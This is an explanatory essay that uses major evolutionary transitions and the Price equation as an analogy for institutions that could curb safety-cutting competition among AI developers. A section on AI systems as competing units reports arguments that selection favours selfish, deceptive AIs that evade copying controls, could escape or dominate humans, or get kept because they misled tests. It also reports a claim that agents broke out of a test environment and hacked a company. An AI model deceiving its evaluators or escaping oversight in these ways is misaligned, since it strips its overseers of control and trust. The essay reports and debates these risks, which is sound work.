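# Major evolutionary transitions as a model for AI governance: how higher-level units suppress competition among their members

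## Levels of selection and how new kinds of individual arise

A major evolutionary transition is an event in which units that once reproduced independently come to reproduce only as parts of a larger unit. Genes joined into genomes, microbes into complex cells, cells into bodies, and insects into colonies. *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, brought these events together. A research field has since grown around a problem they share, which is that the members of a group compete with one another and can ruin the group by doing so. Whether regulators, industry associations or treaties could similarly restrain competition among AI developers depends first on how bodies and colonies restrain it among their members.

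### Selection at more than one level

A population evolves by natural selection when its members vary, when offspring inherit some of the variation, and when the inherited differences affect how many offspring a member leaves. This definition is not limited to animals and plants. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes life as a nested hierarchy (genes within chromosomes, cells within organisms, organisms within insect societies) in which the entities at each level vary, reproduce and pass on traits. Selection can therefore act on several levels at once. Within-group selection refers to differences in success among the members of one group, and between-group selection refers to differences among whole groups. George Price's equation, introduced later, separates the two exactly.

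Selection at one level can favour a trait that selection at another level opposes. Suppose a mutation makes one cell in an animal divide twice as fast as its neighbours. By the time each neighbour has about a thousand descendants, after ten divisions, the mutant has about a million. Selection among the cells of that body therefore strongly favours the mutant line. But the line is a tumour, and if it kills the animal, the mutant cells die too and leave nothing to the next generation. Selection among animals opposes the trait because animals that control their cells poorly leave fewer young.

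A trait that cannot last in the long term can still keep arising and spreading for a while. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, argues that this happens because cells pass through many generations in the lifetime of one body, so selection among cells harms the body before selection among bodies can act. The faster members can evolve compared with their group, the more their competition can harm it.

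### Which events count

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry listed eight transitions, by the count of Robin and colleagues (2021). They characterised a transition both as a change in how organisms store and transmit information and as a loss of independent replication, where entities that could once copy themselves alone can do so only as parts of a larger whole. The two descriptions do not cover the same set of events, and most disputes over the list result from this difference.

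Okasha (2022), in *The Major Transitions in Evolution—A Philosophy-of-Science Perspective*, would keep only the loss of independence. That would remove the genetic code, the move from RNA to DNA, sex and human language from the list, and leave events similar enough that one theory might explain them all. Herron would also remove the genetic code and language, but he would add neglected events that fit. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, defends the double description, arguing that new levels of organisation usually came with new kinds of inheritance. For instance, a body with specialised tissues needs cells that pass on their specialised state when they divide. However, his revised list has no separate entry for sex, and it adds one for plastids, the compartments in which plant cells carry out photosynthesis.

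| Before | After | Standing in later lists |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Populations of molecules in compartments | Undisputed, as part of the origin of the first cells |
| Independent genes, probably of RNA | Chromosomes | Undisputed, as part of the origin of the first cells |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA as gene, protein as enzyme | Disputed: Szathmáry keeps the genetic code, Okasha and Herron drop it |
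| Simple cells such as bacteria (prokaryotes) | Cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes) | Undisputed |
| Asexual clones | Sexual populations | Szathmáry and Okasha both drop it |
| Single-celled organisms | Animals, plants and fungi | Undisputed |
| Solitary individuals | Colonies with non-reproductive castes | Undisputed |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language | Disputed: Szathmáry keeps it, Okasha and Herron drop language |

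The narrower definition is more useful for a question about competition among members, because every event that meets it produced a group that its own members could have broken up.

### Why the parts did not destroy the whole

Leo Buss, in *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987), raised the problem for animal bodies. Only some of a body's many cell lines end up in sperm or eggs, and a mutant line that entered that group would spread even if it harmed the animal somewhat. Maynard Smith generalized the point a year later, writing in a passage Frank quotes that individuality at the higher level required that "the disruptive effects of selection at the lower level be suppressed." Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, raised the same problem for the earliest life. Small replicating molecules had to cooperate before they could copy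 genetic material accurately, and Frank asked why parasites, which took the benefits of the group and contributed nothing, did not outcompete the contributors.

According to Szathmáry, the first molecules were copied so inaccurately that selection could preserve only single genes, which then competed with one another. The chemist Manfred Eigen proposed a ring of molecules in which each helped to copy the next. Such a ring can persist for a time, but a parasitic molecule that accepts help and gives none replicates faster than the helpers.

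When a small number of genes share a membrane that grows and divides, chance gives some daughter compartments a balanced set of useful genes and others many parasitic ones. The balanced compartments grow better and produce more daughters. Selection among compartments can outweigh selection within them because each compartment holds few genes compared with the number of compartments in the population, no genes move between compartments, and each compartment has a single parent.

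Genes then became linked in a chromosome, so they were copied together and none could replicate faster than the others. In models, chromosomes spread even though longer molecules are at a disadvantage in copying. Szathmáry describes the chromosome as "a conflict-mediating institution", and biologists call any group trait that reduces selection within the group a conflict mediator.

### Shared genes

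Biologists have two broad answers to the problem, which Frank treats as the two main forces in the evolution of cooperation. One is kin selection. If the members of a group carry the same genes, a member that gives up its own reproduction to help the others still passes those genes on through them.

How far it reaches depends on relatedness, written *r*, which measures how strongly a unit's own trait predicts the trait in the group around it. This is different from the proportion of all genes that two individuals share. Two human strangers have nearly identical genomes because most genes hardly vary, but *r* between them is 0 because a carrier of an uncommon variant is no more likely than chance to find it in a stranger. Cells that descend from one fertilised egg carry the same variants, new mutations aside, so *r* between them is 1. It is ordinarily 1/2 between full siblings and 1/4 between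 aunt and niece.

Under Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a tendency to help spreads when *rB* > *C*, where *r* is the relatedness between helper and recipient, *B* is the recipient's gain in offspring, and *C* is the helper's loss. Help to a full sibling (*r* = 1/2) must therefore bring the sibling more than twice what the helper loses, while help to an identical cell (*r* = 1) need only bring more than the helper loses.

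The value of *r* also depends on whether the unit counts as a member of its own group. Frank counts it, which gives whole-group relatedness. In a group of ten strangers, *r* is then 1/10 rather than 0, because a member picked at random has a one-in-ten chance of being the unit itself. A unit therefore has a small stake in its group even when it is unrelated to the other members, and that stake shrinks as the group grows.

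### Repression of competition

The other answer does not require shared genes. If members have no means of outcompeting one another, each can do better only when the whole group does better. From here on, "suppression" means any arrangement that reduces what a member can gain by outcompeting other members in ways that harm the group.

Animals and plants usually carry two copies of each gene. In fair meiosis, each copy has an equal chance of entering a sperm or egg, so a gene is passed on more often only when the organism leaves more offspring.

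In germline sequestration, an organism early in its development sets aside the few cells that may contribute to offspring. Any other line of cells dies with the body, however fast it multiplies.

In policing, fellow members or specialists remove the gains of selfish members, at some loss to themselves. For example, honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs that would develop into males, but other workers find and eat these eggs.

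Biologists have used both policing and kinship to explain why the cells in an animal's body cooperate. Buss thought that mutations arise in a growing body often enough for cell lines to compete seriously, and that an early germline evolved to police them. Maynard Smith replied that kinship already prevents most of this competition, because an animal begins as a single cell and its cells are therefore almost perfectly related. Frank presents this as a disagreement about how much variation new mutations create, and so how much self-restraint kinship can produce.

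Researchers still disagree about how much relatedness and repression of competition each contribute. From his 1995 model, Frank concluded that self-restraint through relatedness was not enough to increase social complexity, and that groups also needed mutual policing. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) reviewed the record in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* and gave repression a minor part. They point out that permanent multicellularity and permanent insect colonies arose only where groups were clones or the families of parents that mated for life, so there was little or no competition to repress. They also cite theory that the benefit of extra repression levels off, so selection tends to produce only partial repression. Their main exception is policing among ants, bees and wasps.

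The biologist Jacobus Boomsma holds a stronger version of this view, that conflict hardly mattered when the transitions began. In *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, Bourke (2023) agrees about the first bodies, which were small clones. But he argues that those clones could start without conflict only because their genomes had already brought older conflicts under control, partly through fair meiosis.

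He disagrees about insects. In a family with one mother and one father, a daughter is as closely related to her siblings as to her own young (1/2), so she loses nothing by staying to help. If she replaces her mother as the breeder, her relatedness to the young being raised is still 1/2, but her mother gets grandchildren (1/4) instead of offspring (1/2), and her sisters get nieces and nephews (1/4 in termites, 3/8 in ants, bees and wasps, whose males develop from unfertilised eggs) instead of siblings (1/2). The same family structure that makes helping easy therefore also creates conflict over who breeds.

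Much of this dispute concerns timing. High relatedness explains well how groups of relatives got started, but West and colleagues accept that ants, bees and wasps later had to suppress conflict to complete their transition. The evidence is thinner for groups of unrelated partners, such as the host cell and the bacterium that formed the complex cell. Szathmáry names fairness in reproduction as the main control on conflict in such unions. West and colleagues call the role of repression in these cases unclear, but suspect it was unimportant here too, because symbionts have little to compete over when a host passes a single clone of them to its offspring.

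### From cooperation to a new individual

Cooperation is common in nature but rarely leads to a completed transition. West and colleagues set two conditions for a transition. The members must be unable to replicate outside the group, and conflict among them must be so slight that biologists can treat the group as a single organism.

Honeybee colonies have little internal conflict and members that depend on one another, but other groups meet only one of these conditions or neither. Social aphids have little conflict, but their queens can still breed if the soldiers are removed. *Melipona* bees cannot live apart from their colonies, yet between 5 and 14 per cent of individuals compete to become queens, which is a waste for the colony. Slime moulds meet neither condition. Their cells feed alone, but in harsh conditions they gather into a slug of around 100,000 cells and form a stalk that lifts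 the spores. Some strains cheat by contributing too few cells to the stalk, and the cells can go back to living singly.

Bourke divides the path to a transition into three stages: a group forms, holds together, and is transformed as its members specialise. Members usually lose their independence in the last stage. In the more complex termite species, the queen can no longer feed her young and the workers can no longer produce any, so neither can reproduce without the other. Bacteria that live inside a host can also lose useful genes by chance, and the host may then take over the missing function. West and colleagues note that there is almost no research on why particular abilities disappear. They also treat dependence as relative to a defined group, because every organism depends on others in some way. A male lion needs a lioness to reproduce and zebras to eat, but only his own cells are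 parts of him.

The loss is not absolutely permanent, nor is the suppression complete. Some parasites have lost their mitochondria, the compartments that supply most complex cells with energy. Cancer shows that natural selection can still act on individual cells after a transition, so *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* goes too far when it states that selection no longer acts on the parts individually. West and colleagues make the more defensible claim that conflict among genes and cells persists, at a level low enough to ignore for most purposes.

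These conditions also explain why larger rewards for cooperation do not by themselves bring a transition closer. Under Hamilton's rule, helping spreads despite low relatedness if the benefit is large enough. But the members still have different interests and will compete wherever competing benefits them.

Human society is the most contested entry on the list. Szathmáry keeps it because language made possible large groups of non-relatives who negotiate a division of labour. West and colleagues judge that humans depend on each other too little and conflict too much to qualify. Stephen Stearns suggested in 2007 that humans may have "stalled" partway through a transition, but Okasha warns against assuming that cooperation leads to a transition unless something blocks it. Intermediate levels of cooperation may be stable, and transitions may need rare conditions. Multicellular life has evolved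 at least sixteen times, but the vast majority of prokaryotic lineages have never made a transition.

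## The claim about AI developers and who has made it

Companies that train AI models compete for customers and investment. A company that spends less time on safety can release a more capable model sooner, so competition may reward companies for cutting safety work. If many of them do so, they harm the larger group they belong to. Genes, cells and worker insects can also gain by harming their group, and many of the groups that lasted had ways of suppressing that kind of competition. The conclusion is that people should look for institutions that suppress it among AI developers too.

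An analogy with bodies and colonies can suggest where to look, but it cannot show that a regulator or a treaty would work. The biological part of the argument is also weak, because West and colleagues say that shared genes, rather than suppression, mainly made the transitions possible. AI developers have no equivalent of shared genes, so they would have to rely more on suppression than cells did.

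| Higher unit | Lower unit | Selfish gain | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | Gene | Entering more than half of the sperm or eggs | Fair meiosis |
| Body | Cell | Multiplying faster than other cells and entering the germline | Germline sequestration |
| Insect colony | Worker | Laying eggs of its own | Other workers, which eat the eggs |
| AI industry | AI developer | Releasing a more capable model sooner by spending less on safety | Open: candidates include licences, audits, regulators and treaties |

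Biologists have observed the arrangements in the genome, the body and the colony, while the one for the AI industry is a proposal. Even what counts as the higher-level unit is open to choice. If an accident at one company led governments to restrict all of them, the industry would suffer as a group and could be the higher-level unit. If someone used an AI model to design a pandemic, most of the victims would have no connection with the industry, so the unit would have to be a state or humanity. The choice matters because developers have a self-interested reason to accept suppression of competition only where the harm also falls on them.

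### Developers as the competing units

The closest published version of the argument is *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks* (2024), an essay in which the entrepreneur Kristian Rönn summarises part of his book *The Darwinian Trap*. Rönn argues that natural selection acts on companies and countries as well as living things. When one social media platform gains users through endless scrolling, for example, its rivals have to copy the feature to keep up. He expects AI to follow the same pattern. Some countries may drop their safety rules to attract AI companies, much as tax havens attract capital, which could start a race to the bottom.

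A second essay by Rönn, *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2024), pairs selfish traits from the history of life with whatever suppressed them. He matches genes that insert themselves elsewhere in the genome with suppressor genes, and cancer cells with the immune system and controls on cell division. His last entry is the arms races among countries and enterprises, with a question mark in place of a suppressor.

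Rönn writes that every major transition happened because cooperation suppressed selfishness in this way, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. But he also warns against taking comfort from the record of past transitions. Suppose that ten billion sealed rooms each contain an ecosystem, and that in every generation a harmful mutation destroys the life in one room out of six. After 126 generations about one room is left, and anyone born there would see an unbroken history of survival. The transitions that biologists study are likewise the successes, so they are poor evidence of how often cooperation suppresses selfishness in time.

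Game theorists have modelled AI developers without the comparison to major transitions. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes a model that Han and colleagues published in 2020, in which developers choose between safe and risky development, and the risky choice can end in disaster. In evolutionary models of this kind, players tend to copy more successful strategies, so a strategy can spread without biological reproduction.

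*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies multilevel selection (selection within and between groups) to economic institutions. It compares a person or firm to a gene or cell, and rules, norms and laws to the networks that regulate genes. Harré takes his rules from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who identified eight principles behind communities that successfully manage a shared resource. They include monitoring, penalties that fit the offence, and giving people a say in the rules they must follow. Harré argues that such rules reduce destructive competition within a group.

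Harré shows how with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each spends one year in jail, and if both defect, each spends two. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other spends three years in jail. Defecting therefore shortens a player's sentence by one year whatever the other does, although both would serve less time if both cooperated than if both defected. Harré adds a penalty of *λk* years for a defector, where *k* counts that player's defections and *λ* sets the severity. Once *λk* is greater than 1, defecting leads to a longer sentence than cooperating. With *λ* = 0.4, this happens when *k* reaches three.

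Someone has to count the defections and impose the penalty. Harré subtracts the cost of this work from the benefit of the rules, so a set of rules spreads among organisations only if it still performs better than the alternatives.

In most of Harré's paper, however, the group is a single firm, and its members are the staff and the AI agents they work with. Competition among firms is then selection between groups, which can favour cooperation inside each firm. In the argument about AI developers, the same competition takes place within the group and is what needs to be suppressed.

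Harré's example of the Maine lobster fishery is closer to an industry. Fishers from each harbour defend an informal territory, first with warnings, then by interfering with an intruder's traps, then by destroying gear, and finally by excluding the offender. These independent competitors built the system without a formal design. But lobsters stay in one place and fishers know their neighbours, so one successful fishery is weak evidence about AI companies.

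These works therefore contain the parts of the developer-level model but do not combine them. Rönn describes the problem but does not say what would suppress the competition. Han and colleagues model developers without the biology, and Harré covers both the biology and the institutions but usually applies them to a different group. Nick Bostrom and Guive Assadi have discussed how a world authority might end evolutionary competition altogether. None of these works examines fair meiosis, germline sequestration and worker policing in turn to find what rule would have the same effect on AI developers, so that step is inference.

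### AI systems as the competing units

A separate group of claims is about competition among the AI systems themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will evolve by natural selection, and that selection will favour selfish ones. He expects this pressure to be strongest if AIs adapt rapidly, there are many different kinds of them, and economic or international competition is intense. Much of that competition is among developers. Even if some developers build altruistic AIs, he argues, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

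Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made a related case in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people choose which AI systems to copy, as farmers choose which animals to breed. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and people lose control over which systems spread. The paper argues that selfish replication then reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

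*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), a press release about the paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describes risks in the breeder scenario as well. Farmers have bred animals for traits that do not help the animals escape human control, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help the systems escape. Any imperfect control on copying also favours the systems that evade it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The researchers therefore want complete central human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

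In the same press release, Szathmáry warns of a new "major transition" in which AI replaces or dominates humans. This differs from the transitions that produced bodies and colonies, because replacing humans would not create a group in which either side gave up independent reproduction.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in PNAS in July 2026 that AI is domesticated rather than feral. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), he explains that deception benefits an animal because it helps spread the animal's genes. A language model in use gains nothing comparable, so he regards its deception as only apparent. The argument is less convincing for models in development. Developers keep some versions and discard others, so they could keep a version because it misled their tests.

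Müller and colleagues answered that people will be able to judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour. Boudry accepts that this is probably true but points out that people bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics. A reader of his essay objected that OpenAI's agents had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. That attack is evidence that control can fail, but for AI to become feral in the Darwinian sense, the escaped systems would also have to copy themselves and pass on the traits that helped them escape.

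In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry and Simon Friederich argued that selection guided by people with foresight need not favour selfish AIs, even in a ruthless market. But they agreed with the other side that superintelligent AIs reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg think that people and machines might eventually merge into one evolutionary individual, as a host cell and a bacterium did in the first complex cells, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). The idea is speculative, and the members of the new individual would be people and AI systems rather than companies. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) also applies the major transitions to AI, and adds that a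 higher unit can channel conflict as well as suppress it. For instance, it could set up contests that push its members to specialise.

Boudry's objection to Hendrycks does not refute the argument about developers. If AI systems are domesticated, developers are the breeders, and competition partly determines which traits they select for.

### Whether competition rewards less safety

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked people to play rival companies. They recruited participants online and paired them, and 340 people completed the study. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company that had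 moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

Unsafe development also earned more points in every round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If one player chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe player earned 0.6 and the Unsafe player 2.4. But players who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

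At a maximum of 60 per cent, these payoffs create a dilemma. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would finish with 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27 each. But a player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe would finish with about 5. At a maximum of 10 per cent, there is little reason to suppress competition, because two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each, slightly more than two Safe players.

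From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 per cent. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that people would act more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that personal attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group, so the difference between those two groups may not come from risk alone.

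The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one of the main regressions, which was exploratory, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. In the regression the researchers planned in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Falling behind was associated with more Unsafe choices mainly when both players had just chosen Safe, and whether that result was significant depended on which other variables the regression included.

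Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the race. When the maximum risk was 10 per cent, always choosing Unsafe did best. The best strategy at both 60 and 90 per cent was to copy the rival after the first move, starting with Unsafe at 60 per cent and Safe at 90. In the model, a large enough risk to those who choose Unsafe can favour safety even in a race. But the model fitted the participants' behaviour best when selection was weak and random changes of strategy were common.

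The experiment is also limited more basically as a test of the argument about developers, because it cannot show whether competition in the AI industry rewards less safety or whether the harm reaches anyone else. The researchers set the payoffs so that unsafe development earned more, gave every participant a rival, and had setbacks harm only the player who took the risk. The results can therefore show how people respond when competition rewards less safety.

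A decision by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is more direct evidence. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company will manage the risks of more capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor gave the reason in the title of its report that month, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

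The new condition fits the argument well, because it makes a safety measure depend on the position of rivals. A company that pauses without a lead may let less careful companies overtake it. But a company can also cite its competitors to justify a choice it would have made anyway, and a weaker pledge does not show that its models became less safe. Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training later in 2026, so competition had not prevented every pause.

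## A formal account of selection within and between groups

George Price published an equation for evolutionary change in 1970, and in 1972 he extended it to populations that live in groups. The extended equation splits the change in a trait into a part that arises within groups and a part that arises between them. The two parts can have opposite signs, so careless developers can outgrow careful ones in every group and still become a smaller share of the industry, provided that groups with more careful developers grow enough faster than the others.

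### The Price equation

Suppose that a population consists of several groups, and that some members of each group carry a certain trait. Michod (2022), in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, gives the equation in this form:

*W*Δ*q* = Cov(*Wₛ*, *qₛ*) + E(*Wₛ*Δ*qₛ*)

On the left, *q* is the share of the whole population that carries the trait, and Δ*q* is the change in that share over one generation. *W* is the population's average fitness, here the average number of offspring per member. The letter *s* labels a group, so *qₛ*, Δ*qₛ*, and *Wₛ* are the same quantities within group *s*.

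The between-group term, Cov(*Wₛ*, *qₛ*), is positive if groups with a larger share of carriers have higher fitness, negative if they have lower fitness, and zero if all groups have the same share. The within-group term, E(*Wₛ*Δ*qₛ*), is the average change in that share inside the groups, with more weight on groups that leave more offspring. If the groups differ in size at the start, both terms also give more weight to larger groups.

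The equation follows from arithmetic alone. Each group contributes to the next generation in proportion to *Wₛ*, so *W* times the new overall share equals the average of *Wₛ*(*qₛ* + Δ*qₛ*). Subtracting *W* times the old overall share gives the two terms on the right.

### Two blocs of developers

In a hypothetical example, two blocs each contain ten AI developers, all equal in size. One bloc has eight careful developers and the other has two. Careful developers do safety work that benefits everyone in their bloc, perhaps by preventing accidents that would drive customers away. If *p* is the careful share of a bloc, each careful developer in it multiplies its size by 1 + 2*p* in a year. A careless developer gets the same benefit without the cost of the work, so it multiplies its size by 1.5 + 2*p*. Growth takes the place of fitness here because companies do not have offspring, and shares are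 measured by total size.

| | Mostly careful bloc | Mostly careless bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Careful share at the start (*qₛ*) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Growth of a careful developer | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Growth of a careless developer | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Average growth of the bloc (*Wₛ*) | 2.70 | 1.80 |
| Careful share after one year | 0.77 | 0.16 |

The share of careful developers falls in both blocs but rises overall from 0.500 to 0.524, because the mostly careful bloc now makes up more of the industry. That bloc grows from 10 units to 27, while the other grows only to 18.

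The between-group term is the average of *Wₛqₛ* (1.26) minus the product of the average growth (2.25) and the average careful share (0.5), which gives 0.135. The within-group term is the average of each bloc's growth times the change in its careful share. That product is about −0.08 in both the mostly careful bloc (2.70 × −0.030) and the mostly careless bloc (1.80 × −0.044), so the term is −0.08. The two terms add up to 0.055, and dividing by the mean growth of 2.25 gives the overall rise of 0.024.

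If the same rules apply every year and no developer changes its behaviour or its bloc, the overall share of careful developers peaks at about 0.57 after four years and is below 0.5 after seven. By then about 95 per cent of the industry belongs to the bloc that began as mostly careful, where careless developers have gained on careful ones every year.

Selection between groups also requires the groups to differ. If each bloc began with five careful developers, the between-group term would be zero and the overall careful share would fall to 0.444 in the first year, as it would if all twenty developers belonged to a single group.

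In this example, a conflict mediator could be a rule that lowers the bonus for carelessness, either by fining careless developers or by making all developers pay for the same safety tests.

| Careless bonus | Mean growth | Between-group term | Within-group term | Careful share after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.500 | 0.090 | −0.16 | 0.472 |
| 0.5 | 2.250 | 0.135 | −0.08 | 0.524 |
| 0.25 | 2.125 | 0.158 | −0.04 | 0.555 |
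| 0 | 2.000 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.590 |

Halving the bonus from 0.5 to 0.25 halves the within-group term and brings the careful share to 0.555. If the bonus is above 0.72, the careful share falls overall even though the mostly careful bloc grows faster. A smaller bonus slows the spread of carelessness inside each bloc, but only a bonus of zero stops it.

### Differences between groups that the groups did not cause

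A smaller bonus also raises the between-group term, even though safety work benefits each bloc as much as before. Careless developers grow faster, which raises the average growth of whichever bloc has more of them, so a large bonus offsets part of the careful bloc's advantage. The equation therefore does not always separate the causes of a change by level.

Michod illustrates the problem with an example from the biologist George Williams. Some deer run faster than others, so if a herd splits into groups at random, some groups will be faster on average and more of their members will survive. The covariance is positive, but living in a group has not helped any of the deer survive. Michod calls these pseudo-groups, because the differences among them only reflect differences among individuals.

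The same mistake is possible with developers. If careful companies happened to have richer investors, blocs with more of these companies would grow faster even if safety work helped nobody. Michod and Deborah Shelton therefore ask what an individual's fitness would be if it left its group, which they call its counterfactual fitness. For developers, this would mean estimating how the same company would have grown under another bloc's rules, which cannot be done by comparing growth rates between blocs.

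### Genes that reduce conflict

In the two-bloc example, the size of the careless bonus is fixed from outside. Michod's models, several developed with Denis Roze, show how a group of cells could itself evolve a way to reduce such a bonus.

Each group in these models grows from a single cell. Cells either cooperate or defect, and cooperating slows a cell's division. At each division, a cooperating cell may produce a defecting one through mutation. The models omit mutations in the other direction because random changes are more likely to destroy a complex ability than to create one. A group that starts with a cooperating cell therefore accumulates defectors as it grows.

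Michod, Nedelcu and Roze (2003), in *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of individuality IV*, set the fitness of a group without a separate germline at

*W* = *k*(1 + *βf*)

where *k* is the number of cells in the adult group, *f* is the share that cooperate, and *β* is the benefit of cooperation to the group. Defectors can thus help a group a little by increasing *k*, but they harm it by reducing *f*.

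The ordinary form of a second gene, m, does nothing, while the modifier form, M, changes how the group develops. In the germline version, M reserves some cells for reproduction and makes them divide fewer times, so they collect fewer defecting mutants. In the policing version, cooperating cells spend time and energy monitoring others, which lowers both the advantage of defecting cells and the benefit of cooperation to the group. Michod has also studied modifiers that kill defecting cells or fix the size of the adult group.

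If defecting cells have too large an advantage, cooperation disappears before any modifier can help. Otherwise, cooperators and defectors settle into a balance in which the two terms of the Price equation are equal and opposite. A modifier that then enters the population can upset the balance.

Michod gives an example of an early germline in which defectors divide 1.1 times as fast as cooperators, the mutation rate is 0.003 per division, and *β* is 30. Body cells divide 40 times and germ cells only five. By the formulas in the 2003 paper, a group that starts with a defector grows to 16 units of 2⁴⁰ cells (the number that 40 doublings would produce). All of these cells are defectors, and the group has a fitness of 16. A group that starts with a cooperator grows to only 1.5 units, but about 59 per cent of its cells cooperate, which gives it a fitness of 28.

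Without a germline, however, the group's offspring are a random sample of its cells, so only 59 per cent of the 28, or 16.7, are cooperators. This is barely more than the 16 that a defector leaves. With a germline, about 98 per cent are cooperators, or 27.6. In Michod's simulation of this case, M spreads through the population and cooperation rises in frequency from nearly zero to more than 0.90 in a few dozen generations.

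The main condition in the 2003 paper, for groups that reproduce asexually, is λ < 1. In simplified notation,

λ = (*fₘWₘ*) / (*f*ᴍ*W*ᴍ)

where the subscripts stand for groups without and with the modifier, *W* is the fitness of a group that starts with a cooperating cell, and *f* is now the share of cooperators among the cells that can found new groups. The full formula takes an average in the denominator, because a small sample of germ cells may include more or fewer defectors by chance. M spreads if the group produces more cooperating offspring with it than without it. In the example above, λ is 16.7 divided by 27.6, or about 0.6, if the germline itself costs almost nothing. The germline would therefore still spread if it reduced the group's output by anything up to about 40 per cent.

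A modifier therefore has to reduce fitness less than the conflict it prevents would, and Frank's separate model of policing also sets an upper limit on that reduction. In both models the trait spreads by inheritance. A rule for developers would have to spread another way, such as by other blocs copying it or signing a treaty.

The amount of conflict to prevent depends heavily on assumptions such as the mutation rate and the number of divisions. Michod and colleagues give a single gene a mutation rate that other researchers had estimated for the whole genome of simple organisms, and call this "clearly a leap". With the same mutation rate and the same advantage to defectors, a group contains about 4 per cent defectors after ten divisions and 41 per cent after 40.

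That difference matters to the dispute over how much suppression the first bodies needed. *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of multicellularity* (2001), by Michod and Roze, describes conflict modifiers as a prerequisite for individuality. Michod's earlier *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of individuality I* (1997) also found that cooperation can remain low even when every group starts from one cell and its members are close relatives. But in Bourke's account the first bodies were small clones, and the model produces little conflict in small clones. The modifiers look more important for the growth of large bodies than for the origin of small ones.

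The 2003 paper compared the germline model with the green alga *Volvox carteri* and found that it fit only partly. The model correctly suggests that a germline is most useful where selfish mutants are a threat. In *Volvox* mutants of this kind, body cells turn back into reproductive cells, and the colony loses its ability to swim towards light. These mutants arise fairly often, but biologists have found no established populations of them in nature.

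The model also implies that a germline evolves more easily if all the germ cells descend from one founder cell, but *Volvox carteri* has 16 separate founders. Michod and colleagues explain this by the alga's development, since cells below a certain size become body cells and a single founder's descendants would probably be too small to become germ cells. This explanation is plausible, but they added it after the prediction had failed.

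### Whether a group's fitness can separate from its members'

Michod concludes from these models that a group at first does well to the extent that its members do, but that in a completed transition some members leave no offspring and the group does better for it. Michod and Nedelcu, in *Cooperation and conflict during the unicellular–multicellular and prokaryotic–eukaryotic transitions*, give the sterile workers of insect colonies and the body cells of animals as examples. They say that the group's fitness has become "decoupled" from the fitness of its members, and that cooperation transfers fitness from the lower level to the higher one.

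*Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (Samir Okasha, 2006) divides an evolutionary transition into three stages. In the first, a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members. In the second, the two are only proportional, so if the members of one group do twice as well on average as those of another, the group also does twice as well. In the third, they are no longer proportional.

Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, object that the fitness of cells and of collectives (their word for groups of cells) cannot differ if researchers measure both over the same events. Their proof begins with a population of collectives of different sizes. At each step, a collective may gain cells, lose cells, die, stay the same or release new one-cell collectives. If collectives have a maximum size, the proportion of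 collectives of each size eventually becomes constant.

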